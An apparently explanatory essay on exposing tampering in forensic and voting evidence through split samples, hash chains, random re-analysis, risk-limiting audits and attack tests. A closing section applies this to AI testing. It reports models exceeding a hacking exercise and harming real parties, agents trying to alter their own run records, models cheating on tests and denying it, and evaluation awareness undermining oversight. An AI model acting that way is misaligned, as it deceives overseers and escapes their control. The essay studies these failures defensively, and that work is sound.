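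Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Sochi laboratory, told the *New York Times* in May 2016 how his team had swapped athletes' urine samples during the Games. At night, a colleague passed the bottles through a hole in the wall to the next room, where an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, took them away. The bottles came back open, with their caps intact. The team poured out the urine, replaced it with clean urine that the same athlete had supplied months earlier, and added salt or water until its density matched the figure on the athlete's form. Rodchenkov estimated that they had swapped as many as 100 samples.

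The tests that followed were accurate, but as in Boston, they were run on the wrong material. Observers from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) attended the Games and afterwards praised the testing programme.

WADA asked Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate Rodchenkov's account. McLaren's experts showed that someone could open the bottles without breaking the caps, and they found scratches inside caps from Sochi. The scratches were visible only under a microscope, and nobody had a reason to look for them until Rodchenkov spoke. Some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce, and two from women's ice hockey players contained male DNA.

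McLaren concluded that a wider scheme had run from 2011 to 2015 and had involved or benefited more than 1,000 athletes. Most of it needed no special equipment, because the results were changed at the output stage. When a first test in Moscow was positive, the laboratory told the sports ministry, and if the ministry wanted to protect the athlete, the laboratory reported a negative result.

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) punished 43 Russian athletes over Sochi, and most of them appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The IOC had to prove each violation to the arbitrators' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". In February 2018, the court decided 39 of the appeals. It cleared 28 athletes for lack of evidence and confirmed violations by the other 11, though it reduced their lifetime Olympic bans to a ban from the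 2018 Games.

The arbitrators accepted that proof of a general scheme could support a case against an athlete, but they also wanted evidence that the athlete had taken part. Scratches on a cap can show that somebody opened a bottle, but not that the athlete knew. The evidence against the bobsledder Alexander Zubkov went further, because his samples contained an impossible amount of salt. This meant that somebody had swapped the urine, and Zubkov must have provided the clean urine in advance. The court's secretary general said that its decision did not mean the 28 athletes were innocent.

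The Moscow laboratory also kept a database of its results. In 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA a copy that dated from 2015. In 2018, WADA lifted its suspension of the Russian anti-doping agency, RUSADA, on condition that WADA received the authentic data, and its team copied the database in Moscow in January 2019. When experts compared the two copies, hundreds of suspicious findings in the older one were missing from the newer one, along with many of the raw data files behind them. Somebody had altered or deleted data on 145 of the 298 athletes WADA had picked out as the most suspicious. The newer copy also contained messages, absent from the older one, that made it look as if Rodchenkov had extorted money from athletes.

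A difference between two copies doesn't show which one is genuine, and Russian officials suggested that Rodchenkov and his associates had tampered with the data. But the experts also found traces of deletions made in December 2018 and January 2019, when Rodchenkov had been in the United States for three years and the Russian authorities controlled the laboratory. Some of the changes were made after WADA's team had arrived.

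WADA imposed four years of sanctions on Russian sport, RUSADA disputed them, and the case went to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In December 2020, the arbitrators agreed unanimously that RUSADA had failed to deliver authentic data, but they halved the period to two years and softened the terms. RUSADA had not controlled the database, but it was obliged to make sure that WADA received a genuine copy, so WADA could prove a breach without identifying the person who had deleted anything. In the cases against athletes, the IOC had needed to connect an alteration to an individual. Forensic evidence that is enough to prove a breach by an institution that must keep its records intact can therefore be too weak to prove a case against an athlete.

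### What exposed the alterations

At most one of these five alterations, the one at Randox, came to light because routine quality control caught it and the laboratory acted. Whether Randox counts depends on who first raised the concern about the drug-driving case, and why. Colleagues and a gap in a logbook led to Dookhan, an intern found Woods's deletions by accident, a participant revealed the Sochi swaps, and a second copy of the Moscow database exposed the changes to it.

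It would be wrong to conclude that routine checks are useless. A reviewer in Colorado caught Woods in 2018 by comparing her notes with the instrument, which is just what a reviewer should do. Staff in Boston noticed the missing signatures a year before Dookhan confessed. In both laboratories, managers treated what they had found as an isolated lapse and did not go back through the earlier work thoroughly enough to find the rest. A detection probability therefore has at least three parts:

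d = P(the alteration leaves a trace) × P(someone sees the trace) × P(someone acts on it)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. If they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the chance of exposure is their product, 8%. Doubling the number of reviewers could raise it to 16% at most. A laboratory could raise it further by properly investigating everything a reviewer finds.

Records outside the culprit's control were also important in establishing the extent of the tampering. The instrument files raised the number of Woods's cases known to have altered blanks from 17 to 443, and WADA's older copy showed which athletes' results had disappeared. No comparable record existed for Dookhan's cases, which is partly why the court had to dismiss so many at once.

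### Why known cases cannot give the true rate

If every alteration has the same chance d of being found, and investigators have found k, the best estimate of the total is k/d. With five known cases, the estimate is 10 if d is 0.5 and 500 if d is 0.01. Nobody can work out d from the known cases alone, because nobody knows how many others the same checks missed.

The chance of exposure also differs between alterations. Suppose an analyst who alters data has a 5% chance of exposure in each year that it continues. The chance of escaping exposure is 95% after one year and still 46% after 15. Known cases will therefore over-represent analysts who altered results for years, compared with those who did it once for a result they particularly cared about. They will also over-represent careless people, such as Woods, who left empty cells, and Dookhan, who claimed an output that her colleagues found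 hard to believe.

None of the five alterations took place at the software stage. Analysts may rarely manipulate settings or thresholds, but such manipulation could also be common and go undetected, because an analyst who runs a program several times and reports only the most convenient answer leaves no evidence like a scratched cap or an empty cell.

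## Checks that would expose an alteration, and how to test them

An alteration can be detected only if someone has kept something to compare the result with. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* quotes a definition from draft American voting guidelines, in which an audit verifies "statistical or exact agreement of records from different processes". A laboratory can set up several such comparisons, each of which exposes some alterations and misses others.

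### A sealed half of the sample

A laboratory can make a swap detectable by dividing the swab or the liquid extract as early as possible, sealing both halves, and giving one to a party that doesn't answer to the laboratory, such as a court's evidence store or the defence's own experts. If a second laboratory later finds the same DNA profile in that half, nobody swapped or spiked only the half that the first laboratory kept.

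When a sample is split, who keeps the second half matters more than how good the seal is. In Sochi, the same laboratory held both of each athlete's sample bottles, so the spare bottle could not be used to check the laboratory's own staff.

Comparing the two halves of a split sample cannot show what happened before the split. The comparison also works less well for faint samples. If a person left only three cells, and each is equally likely to end up in either half, there is a one-in-eight chance that a given half contains none. The two halves can therefore disagree without any tampering. Splitting leaves less DNA for each test, so a laboratory may reasonably refuse to divide the smallest samples.

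### Hashes, chains and timestamps

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same code.

*Digital transformation risk management in forensic science laboratories* (Casey and Souvignet, 2020) recommends that laboratories hash their raw data files automatically, and shows that a single command can do it. The example uses two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1. A laboratory starting now should use SHA-256, because researchers have built pairs of different files with the same hash for each of the older functions.

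Casey and Souvignet warn that someone can still forge a file, put it in place of the stored one and set the computer's clock back so that the forgery looks old. Anyone who can replace the file can probably replace a code stored beside it too. A hash chain makes this harder by calculating each code from the new entry and the code before it:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

The example below uses a toy function that a reader can check on a calculator. It adds the previous code to the new value, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. The values are amounts of DNA, and the reagent blank should contain none.

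| Entry | Original value | Code | Value after tampering | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun swab | 412 | 412² = 169,744 → 744 | 412 | 744 |
| Reagent blank | 37 | (744 + 37)² = 609,961 → 961 | 0 | (744 + 0)² = 553,536 → 536 |
| Control sample | 198 | (961 + 198)² = 1,343,281 → 281 | 198 | (536 + 198)² = 538,756 → 756 |

Suppose an analyst goes back a week later and changes the blank from 37 to 0. If she changes nothing else, the code 961 no longer fits. If she recalculates every code, the log is consistent again but ends in 756. Anyone outside the laboratory who received the code 281 the week before can see that something has changed, so one short code held by an outsider protects every earlier entry.

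But if she had typed 0 before the blank went into the log, the codes would have been 744, 536 and 756 from the start, and every later check would have passed. A hash can't detect changes made before it was calculated. Yvonne Woods edited her spreadsheets before importing them, so a hash calculated on import would have protected her edited values. The instrument has to calculate the hash as it writes the file and send it out before an analyst can open the file, though even then the hash doesn't show whose DNA was in the tube.

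An outside timestamp is a signed statement, from a service the laboratory doesn't control, that a code existed by a certain time. A forgery made in June cannot carry a genuine stamp from March, whatever the laboratory's clock shows. But if the laboratory sends its latest code only once a day, an analyst can still rewrite that day's entries before it is sent.

Timestamps also don't stop someone from stamping five versions of a result and later disclosing only one. To prevent this, the DNA program can automatically write every run into a single chain before the operator sees the answer. An analyst who reruns the program until she likes the result then leaves a record of the runs she rejected. She can avoid leaving that record by doing her trial runs on another copy of the program, so the laboratory also needs to control who has a copy.

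Casey and Souvignet recommend a "tamperproof" ledger for the chain of custody and suggest using blockchain technology (essentially a hash chain with copies held by many parties). "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, since a blockchain also preserves false entries. A single laboratory could probably get most of the benefit by sending its latest hash to two or three unconnected outsiders.

### Logs run by the people they record

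Most laboratories track their evidence in a database called a laboratory information management system. Casey and Souvignet describe one for drug tests in which ordinary users could create and read records but not change them. Administrators could change records, and one did, but the system's audit log recorded only the actions of ordinary users.

A clean log, like a record without known faults, is good evidence only if a problem would probably have shown up in it. If honest work always leaves a clean log, and nine in ten alterations would leave a mark, a clean log has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of honest work. If the person who made the alteration can also edit the log or switch it off, the ratio is close to 1, and the log is almost no evidence about that person. It may still be good evidence about colleagues without such access.

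Cybergenetics, which develops TrueAllele, describes the software's audit features in *SWGDAM Guidelines for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2023), a point-by-point reply to guidelines from a committee that advises the FBI on DNA methods. The company says the system automatically records the date and software version for each calculation a user requests. It also says that users see a summary of their settings before submitting a request, passwords protect the database, and only administrators can perform certain tasks.

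These are sensible features that would help an honest laboratory reconstruct what it did. But in its answers about system control, Cybergenetics does not say whether administrators can change the audit records, whether the system logs what administrators do, or whether anyone outside receives a copy. The guidelines didn't cover those points. They called for audit trails "to track changes to system data", and a vendor can meet that guideline with a log that its own staff could rewrite.

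Casey and Souvignet recommend a separate account for every user, strict protection for administrators' accounts, and a record of every logon, command and database change, including the successful ones. They also advise a laboratory investigating its own problems to keep the evidence out of its ordinary database.

They observe that organisations commonly set up logs but look at them only after something has gone wrong, and they advise reviewing the logs routinely. This advice is slightly at odds with their assurance that laboratories can "enable and forget" most of their recommendations. Laboratories can do that with hashing, but an unread log is unlikely to expose anything until somebody becomes suspicious for another reason.

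### Separate people and a verified program

Separating duties means nobody controls both a result and the check on it. One person prepares the sample, another runs the instrument, and a third keeps the log. Hiding an alteration then requires two people to cooperate.

Samms and colleagues describe how the Harris County laboratory in Texas did this for drug tests. It involved more people in each case, replaced handwritten initials with PIN-protected electronic signatures, and photographed colour tests so a reviewer could see them. Its balances recorded each weight automatically and could not be used until they had passed a calibration check. The laboratory reported little effect on turnaround times once staff had adjusted, but gave no figures on whether misconduct became rarer or easier to catch.

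Separation fails if the second person accepts what the first hands over, as the second chemist in Boston accepted Annie Dookhan's vials. It works better when the second person goes back to the original material. It also helps if analysts don't know which sample belongs to the suspect, so they can't aim an alteration at that person.

A digital signature is the equivalent precaution for the program. The vendor hashes the finished program and signs the hash with a secret key, and the laboratory uses the matching public key to check that nobody has changed the program since. The signature does not show that the program came from the source code that reviewers read. Showing that requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who translates the same source code in the same way gets an identical file. In *Caneiro*, Nathaniel Adams could not confirm that the program Bode used came from the code he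 had examined. With a reproducible build, he could have checked by building the program from that code and comparing its hash with the hash of Bode's program.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, notes that checking the software version can show that a machine runs the right program, but not that the program is free of errors. Casey and Souvignet write that even accredited laboratories don't always validate each major release, mostly to save time. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, lets laboratories treat ordinary commercial software as sufficiently validated.

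A signature on the program doesn't cover the environment it runs in either. Casey and Souvignet describe a laboratory where a few DNA systems ran on computers with slightly different hardware. The difference caused reading errors that made the systems use the wrong reference data in some cases, and the laboratory had to repeat the analysis.

### Starting again from the raw data

Re-analysis catches alterations that a signature would miss. A second person starts from the instrument's raw file, repeats every later step with the recorded program version and settings, and compares the answer with the report. This can expose a deleted value, an undeclared setting or an edited number in the report, but not a swapped sample or a raw file that was changed before it was hashed.

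The laboratory has to keep the raw files. Casey and Souvignet describe a death penalty case in which a court ordered a laboratory to give the defence raw DNA data that it had not kept. Specialists had to write a program to find and reassemble fragments of the files on an old hard disk. In another case, the laboratory gave every party the data and free viewing software, so they could check the results without buying licences.

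Some DNA programs explore possible genotypes at random and give a slightly different ratio each time. The person repeating the analysis needs to know how much the ratio normally varies, and will not notice an alteration smaller than that. Recording the random numbers the program started from solves this, because a repeat run should then give exactly the same ratio.

Few laboratories could afford to repeat everything, but they can repeat a random share. Suppose a laboratory selects each finished result for re-analysis with probability q, and that re-analysis always reveals an alteration. An altered result escapes selection with probability 1 − q. If analysts have altered k results, and the selections are independent, all k escape with probability (1 − q)^k. So:

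P(catching at least one) = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 2%, the chance of catching at least one of 150 alterations is 1 − 0.98^150, or about 95%. If only one result is altered, the chance of catching it is 2%. An analyst who altered 25 results a month would have a 40% chance of being caught in the first month and a 99.8% chance within a year. Random re-analysis is therefore a good defence against habitual cheating, provided the laboratory looks into the rest of an analyst's work as soon as it finds one altered result.

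An audit that repeats a sample of results gives an individual defendant little protection. Suppose a laboratory reports 10,000 results in a year, repeats about 200 of them and finds nothing wrong. Up to 150 of its results, or 1.5%, could still be altered. If there were a 1.5% chance that somebody had altered an innocent defendant's result to incriminate him, the report could favour the prosecution by a factor of at most about 67, even if the program had printed 11.5 trillion. The 1.5% is the worst case that the audit leaves open, not an estimate. Known offenders such as Woods and Dookhan seem mostly to have wanted to save work. But an analyst who wanted to frame someone would need to alter only one result, and the audit would have a 98% chance of missing it.

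Repeating that defendant's own analysis would help him far more. A laboratory could keep q at 2% for routine work and raise it to 100% for any result that a party disputes or that could decide a case.

The selection also has to be unpredictable and made after the result is final, because an analyst who knows which cases will be checked can alter only the others. If re-analysis reveals an alteration only with probability r, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − qr)^k. If the alteration is a swapped swab and the re-analysis starts from the raw file, r is zero, and even repeating every case would not reveal the swap.

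### Software independence

Voting researchers have studied how to check a result without trusting the computer that produced it. After 2002, many American polling places used touchscreen machines that kept votes only in memory. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* points out that computers count well but are "not good at producing evidence that they have counted correctly".

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, proposed requiring voting systems to be software-independent, meaning that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. To test for this, Rivest suggests imagining an attacker who has the source code and can secretly replace any of the software. If that attacker could change the outcome without fear of detection, the system is not software-independent.

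Rivest and Wack did not think testing could remove this dependence. In one election, a system that officials expected to hold 10,000 votes could hold only 3,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. Rivest and Wack thought a common precaution, running some machines in a mock election on election day, would probably not have revealed the problem. Malicious software could also work correctly during a mock election if somebody gave it a signal.

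Paper ballots can meet the requirement. A voter marks the ballot by hand, a scanner counts it, and officials keep the paper. Altered scanner software can change the count but not the marks. *Software Independence*, by the manufacturer VotingWorks, explains this for the company's own machines. If the paper can also legally replace the wrong count, officials can correct the outcome without holding the election again, and Rivest and Wack call the system strongly software-independent. The voluntary federal guidelines for American voting systems have included software independence since February 2021.

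*A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a system that people could verify from an election that somebody has verified. Paper ballots don't show that a result is correct until someone examines them. The paper adds that a system is software-independent only relative to particular audits, which must be legal and affordable. A system does not really meet the requirement if the only way to detect an alteration is a test that nobody will ever pay for.

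### How a few hundred ballots can check millions

In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen ballots by hand until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop before a full count when the reported outcome is wrong.

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes a version simple enough to do with pencil and paper. Suppose the reported winner got 60% of the vote. The auditors subtract one percentage point to allow for error, which leaves 59%. They start with T = 1 and multiply it by 2 × 0.59 = 1.18 for each ballot they check that is for the winner, and by 2 × 0.41 = 0.82 for each ballot for anyone else. They stop when T passes 9.9. If T falls below 0.011, they count all the ballots.

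T is a likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of the sampled ballots if the winner got 59% of the vote with their probability if the vote was tied. As with DNA evidence, a correct ratio rarely gets large when the proposition it favours is false, so in a tied election T has only about a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 9.9. The chance is smaller if the reported winner actually lost. The audit could stop after 14 ballots if all of them were for the winner, since 1.18^14 is 10.15. On average it needs 120 ballots if the winner got 60% of the vote, 480 for 55% and 3,860 for 52%, almost regardless of how many people voted.

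If the scanner records how it read each ballot, auditors can compare individual ballots with those records, which usually takes less work. In an example with 10,000 ballots, 4,000 for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up, auditors can meet a 10% risk limit by checking 96 ballots if they find no discrepancies.

Texas began its first official audit of this kind in November 2026. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to make the random selection (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). James Talarico had won the Senate race by about 12 points. With a lead that large and a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's method would need an average of about 330 of the roughly ten million ballots.

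One critic, the podcaster Joe Oltmann, objected that "a dice roll is not an audit" and demanded a full hand count and every chain-of-custody record. The dice only ensure that nobody can predict which ballots the auditors will examine, so his objection to them is mistaken. But he had a point about custody. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or removed ballots, the audit "might be mere theater". *PROVIDENCE* (2022), which introduces a method that Rhode Island has used, likewise recommends a separate audit of how officials stored the ballots. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) also states that the paper trail is convincing only if it is complete and intact.

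### The laboratory's equivalent of a paper ballot

For a laboratory, the requirement would be that an unnoticed change to an instrument's software or the DNA program cannot cause an undetectable change in the reported result. The sealed half of the sample serves as the paper ballot, and the hand count is a retest by a second laboratory that uses another make of instrument and another company's program.

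The comparison with voting is imperfect because people can read a ballot directly but need an instrument to read DNA. Rivest and Wack were sceptical of using a second vendor's machine in place of a record that people can read. Separate teams of programmers do tend to make the same mistakes on difficult inputs. A second vendor's program protects better against deliberate alteration than against these shared mistakes, because an attacker would have to get into two unrelated systems.

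A hand count also produces a number that can replace the wrong one, whereas a second likelihood ratio can legitimately differ from the first. The programs in *Anderson* disagreed so widely that somebody could have multiplied a ratio by a million and stayed within their range. To catch such a change, the laboratory has to decide beforehand how large a difference it will investigate, and repeat the calculation with the original program and settings as well as with a different program.

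A laboratory can come closest to software independence with simple samples. An analyst can check a printed chart of the DNA signals for the suspect's alleles and work out a rough ratio by hand. Nobody can do this for a faint mixture of five people's DNA, so the result will depend partly on software whatever the laboratory does.

### Attacking the checks on purpose

To test whether its checks would expose an alteration, a laboratory can have someone try to make one undetected. The laboratory's claim about its checks has to specify an attacker to be testable, for example: "An analyst with an administrator's password, who knows all our checks, cannot turn a non-match into a match without someone noticing within 30 days."

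People who didn't design the checks then alter some invented cases, while the reviewers do their normal work without knowing which cases are invented. The testers leave other invented cases untouched, because a check that always raises the alarm would catch every alteration but be useless. Jamroga and colleagues noticed this problem in the original definition of software independence, which, read literally, is met by a system that rejects every result. For each attempt, the testers record what they changed, which check revealed it, how long that took and what managers did about it. They record unnoticed attempts in the same detail.

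If reviewers catch all of 60 alterations, then by the 3/n rule we can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 5%. This holds only for alterations like the ones the testers tried, and a real attacker would look for one they hadn't thought of. An alteration that reviewers miss is therefore more informative than another one they catch, because it reveals a gap the laboratory can close.

Researchers have run a test of this kind with members of the public, using voting machines that take votes on a touchscreen and then print a paper ballot for the voter to check. Jamroga and colleagues cite considerable evidence that voters rarely check these printouts and are unlikely to notice altered votes. In one of the experiments, published in 2020, Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan set up a mock polling place with machines programmed to change one vote on every printout.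 When voters were not prompted to check, fewer than 7% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

If a machine changed 100 votes and each affected voter had a 7% chance of complaining, the formula for random re-analysis gives a 1 − 0.93^100, or 99.9%, chance that at least one would complain. But the voters would have no proof, and poll workers would probably assume that the few who complained had pressed the wrong button. The paper would then match the altered count, so a risk-limiting audit would confirm the wrong result.

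In April 2021, the makers of the messaging app Signal examined software from Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools police use to copy and read the contents of phones. They reported that a specially made file on a phone could take control of the Cellebrite program that read it. According to Signal's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective*, someone could then alter past and future reports undetectably. Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerabilities in Cellebrite* explains that the changes would not show up in the timestamps or the checksums, which are short codes like hashes. The file might also write altered evidence back to the phone, where a clean copy of the program would find it.

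Signal's published demonstration only made the program display a message. This showed that outsiders could take control of the program, and Signal inferred that they could also make undetectable changes. The inference is reasonable, because a program under an attacker's control can calculate new checksums for whatever it has altered. But it doesn't hold for reports whose hashes somebody had already sent elsewhere, because later changes to those reports would be detectable. Stanford CIS (2021), a law and technology centre, described Signal's work as apparent retaliation after Cellebrite announced that it could extract Signal's data from unlocked Android phones.

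In *Our Mission Remains Clear*, Cellebrite replied that Signal had shown the problem in a "sterile environment" without many real-world safeguards. It issued a minor update within hours and assured customers that its results were forensically sound. The point about safeguards is fair in principle, because other checks might well expose an alteration that the program would miss. Cellebrite could have supported it by repeating the attack with those safeguards in place and reporting which of them detected the alteration. ABA Journal's *Lawyer seeks new trial based on alleged cybersecurity flaws in phone-cracking product* reports that a Maryland lawyer soon asked for a new trial for a client, in a case that he said relied largely on evidence from a Cellebrite device.

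Forensic laboratories usually think of attackers as outsiders or dishonest staff. They might easily overlook that the attacker could also be the person who owned a phone before the police seized it.

### An argument for one result

Suppose a laboratory reports a likelihood ratio of 40 million for a suspect's DNA on a knife handle. It could structure its case against tampering like a safety case, starting with the limited claim that, after a technician divided the swab, no one acting alone could have altered the evidence to produce this ratio without a check exposing it.

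The technician divided the swab on video, before the police had a suspect, and sent one half to the court's evidence store. The laboratory's instrument sent a hash of the raw file to an outside timestamp service as soon as it finished. The DNA program recorded every run in a hash chain, and the chain contains one run for this case. A second laboratory repeated the analysis from the raw file with a signed copy of the same program and got 38 million, well within the normal variation. It then tested the stored half on its own instrument, with another company's program, and found the same profile.

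| Alteration after the split | What would expose it | Who would have to cooperate to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps or spikes the laboratory's half | The stored half gives a different profile | The analyst and the keeper of the stored half |
| Someone edits the raw file after the hash | The hash no longer matches | The analyst and someone at the timestamp service |
| Someone changes the instrument's software, so that it writes a false file | The second laboratory's instrument gives a different profile | Whoever changed it and the second laboratory's analyst |
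| Someone uses a different program or setting | The repeat analysis gives a different ratio | The analysts at both laboratories |
| Someone edits the number in the report | The chain and the repeat analysis show another number | The author of the report, whoever keeps the chain's outside copy, and the second laboratory's analyst |

The laboratory would also need records of attack tests to show that its reviewers notice when two of these things disagree. An opponent should ask for those records first, because the table shows only what the checks could reveal.

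The claim doesn't cover anything before the split. The technician, acting alone, could have swapped the whole swab, though the video and the lack of a suspect at the time make that unlikely. After the split, the simplest way to defeat every check is for the laboratory's analyst and the keeper of the evidence store to collude. Once the police had a suspect, the two could replace both halves with material carrying that person's DNA, provided they did it before the laboratory ran its test. The hash, chain, signature, repeat analysis and second laboratory's test would then all support the wrong identification. If a court put the chance of such collusion at one in 100,000, the report could favour the prosecution by a factor of at most 100,000, not 40 million.

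## The same standard applied to AI models

Engineers can check a DNA program's output against a written formula, but nobody has written down everything that a large AI model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT should do. Developers write the code that trains the model, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Reading the source code, as Adams did in *Caneiro*, would therefore reveal little about what the model will do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives a related reason for regulating AI: people often cannot find out why a system made a particular decision.

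*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced models, notes that in some uses these models meet a common definition of a safety-critical system, because a failure could kill people or cause significant damage to property. A checker who followed IEEE 1012 would start from testable requirements, but these are hard to write for an AI model. The requirement "The model must not help anyone cause serious harm" is not much more testable than "The machine must be safe to use", since people can disagree about whether a given answer violates it.

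The Therac-25's testers could have tried every delay from one second to twelve, but nobody can try every input to a model that accepts any text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different messages of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but testers have no way to list the ones that make sense.

Models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different behaviour. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong in one run,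 and about a 10% chance of seeing nothing wrong in ten.

Unlike a DNA program, an AI model that can use a computer might edit its own test results. OpenAI has reported that its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) tried to alter the records of their own runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR, an outside evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with their written reasoning. Testers still need a record of the run, because they cannot rely on the model to say what it did. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it. Testers therefore have to treat the model like an analyst with access to the files, and keep the record where the model cannot change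 it.

### What a clean test record assumes

"No dangerous behaviour appeared in testing, so the model is safe" is the AI version of the argument from a record without known faults. It needs at least four premises:

1. The tests are representative, so the model behaves in them as it will in use.
2. The model is consistent enough that the testers' runs would have included any dangerous behaviour that matters.
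3. Someone would have noticed such behaviour and recorded it correctly.
4. Neither the model nor the way people use it changes after the tests.

Ariane 4's flights were unrepresentative because Ariane 5 flew a different path. A test of an AI model can be unrepresentative because the model recognises it as a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers models that the institute tested before release. In one of these tests, according to 凤凰网科技, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation.

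Suppose testers had 3,000 clean runs of this kind. By the 3/n rule, they could normally rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. But if the model might behave differently when it suspects a test, only the other 4% of the runs, 120 of them, are evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Those 120 runs rule out only a rate above one in 40. Even this overstates the evidence, because the 120 runs are not a random sample, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

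The 96% figure does not show that the model could tell tests from real work, or that its suspicion made it behave better. If the same suspicion came up in 90% of real tasks, it would barely distinguish the two, whereas at 2% it would have a likelihood ratio of 48 in favour of a test.

Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company used tools that read a model's internal activity to score transcripts from its behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the scores indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour had changed, or by how much. This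 is a serious gap, because a suspicion of being tested that makes a model slightly more polite matters much less than one that stops it from attacking somebody.

AISI and Anthropic ran into the same problem when they investigated the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that the two organisations disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test.

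A model can also mistake real life for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence than its bad behaviour.

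*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged about 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Some drop is inevitable, since four independent answers that each have a 97% chance of being correct are all correct only about 89% of the time. But these models could solve at least one version of every task, so their failures were mostly lapses on tasks they could do.

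The questions came from a set on which at least one model had already made a mistake, so the results exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also measure wrong answers, not dangerous acts. The 9 runs out of 43 are more direct evidence that one good run proves little about whether a model is dangerous. Rare behaviour also matters when a model is widely used, because one dangerous act in a million runs becomes about ten a day if people run the model ten million times a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million with 95% confidence, testers would need three million representative runs without a dangerous act.

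Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion should be a limit on how often the model misbehaves under stated conditions, which is weaker than saying the model is safe. Developers also update their models and connect them to new tools, and each change can make the old tests less relevant, as with other software.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

A safety case can combine test results with reasons to believe that they carry over to real use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence used in AI safety cases. Some claims are that a system is safe outright, and others are that it is safe only under stated constraints. One kind of argument compares the system with a baseline to show that it is no worse. Another is that containment would prevent the system from doing much harm even if it tried. The evidence includes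 benchmark results, formal analysis, and explanations of the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

The Google DeepMind case that Barrett and colleagues reviewed from outside was based on the claim that the model was incapable of scheming against its developers, whatever its inclinations. This argument is convenient because testers can measure abilities more easily than intentions. But it weakens as models improve, so developers have to rely more on claims about what a model is inclined to do, or restrict what it can access.

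Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out claims of this harder kind. Apollo is an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, by which it means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. It concentrates on "subversion", a model's attempts to undermine its developers' means of aligning and controlling it or its successors. According to Apollo, developers must be able to make four claims with confidence before they can safely continue:

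- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted subversion while the developer used it internally.
- Someone would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

This is an outline rather than a finished case for a particular model, but it is specific enough to criticise. The last of its four claims, about detection, is the weakest, and two of the others depend heavily on it. "Never attempted" can only mean that nobody noticed an attempt, and the evaluations also depend on testers recognising what they see. If testers would probably miss subversion, a clean record is weak evidence that none occurred.

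That claim may also be getting harder to defend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A developer could support the claim by planting known examples of subversive reasoning among ordinary records and counting how many the reviewers find, though the result would apply only to examples like the planted ones.

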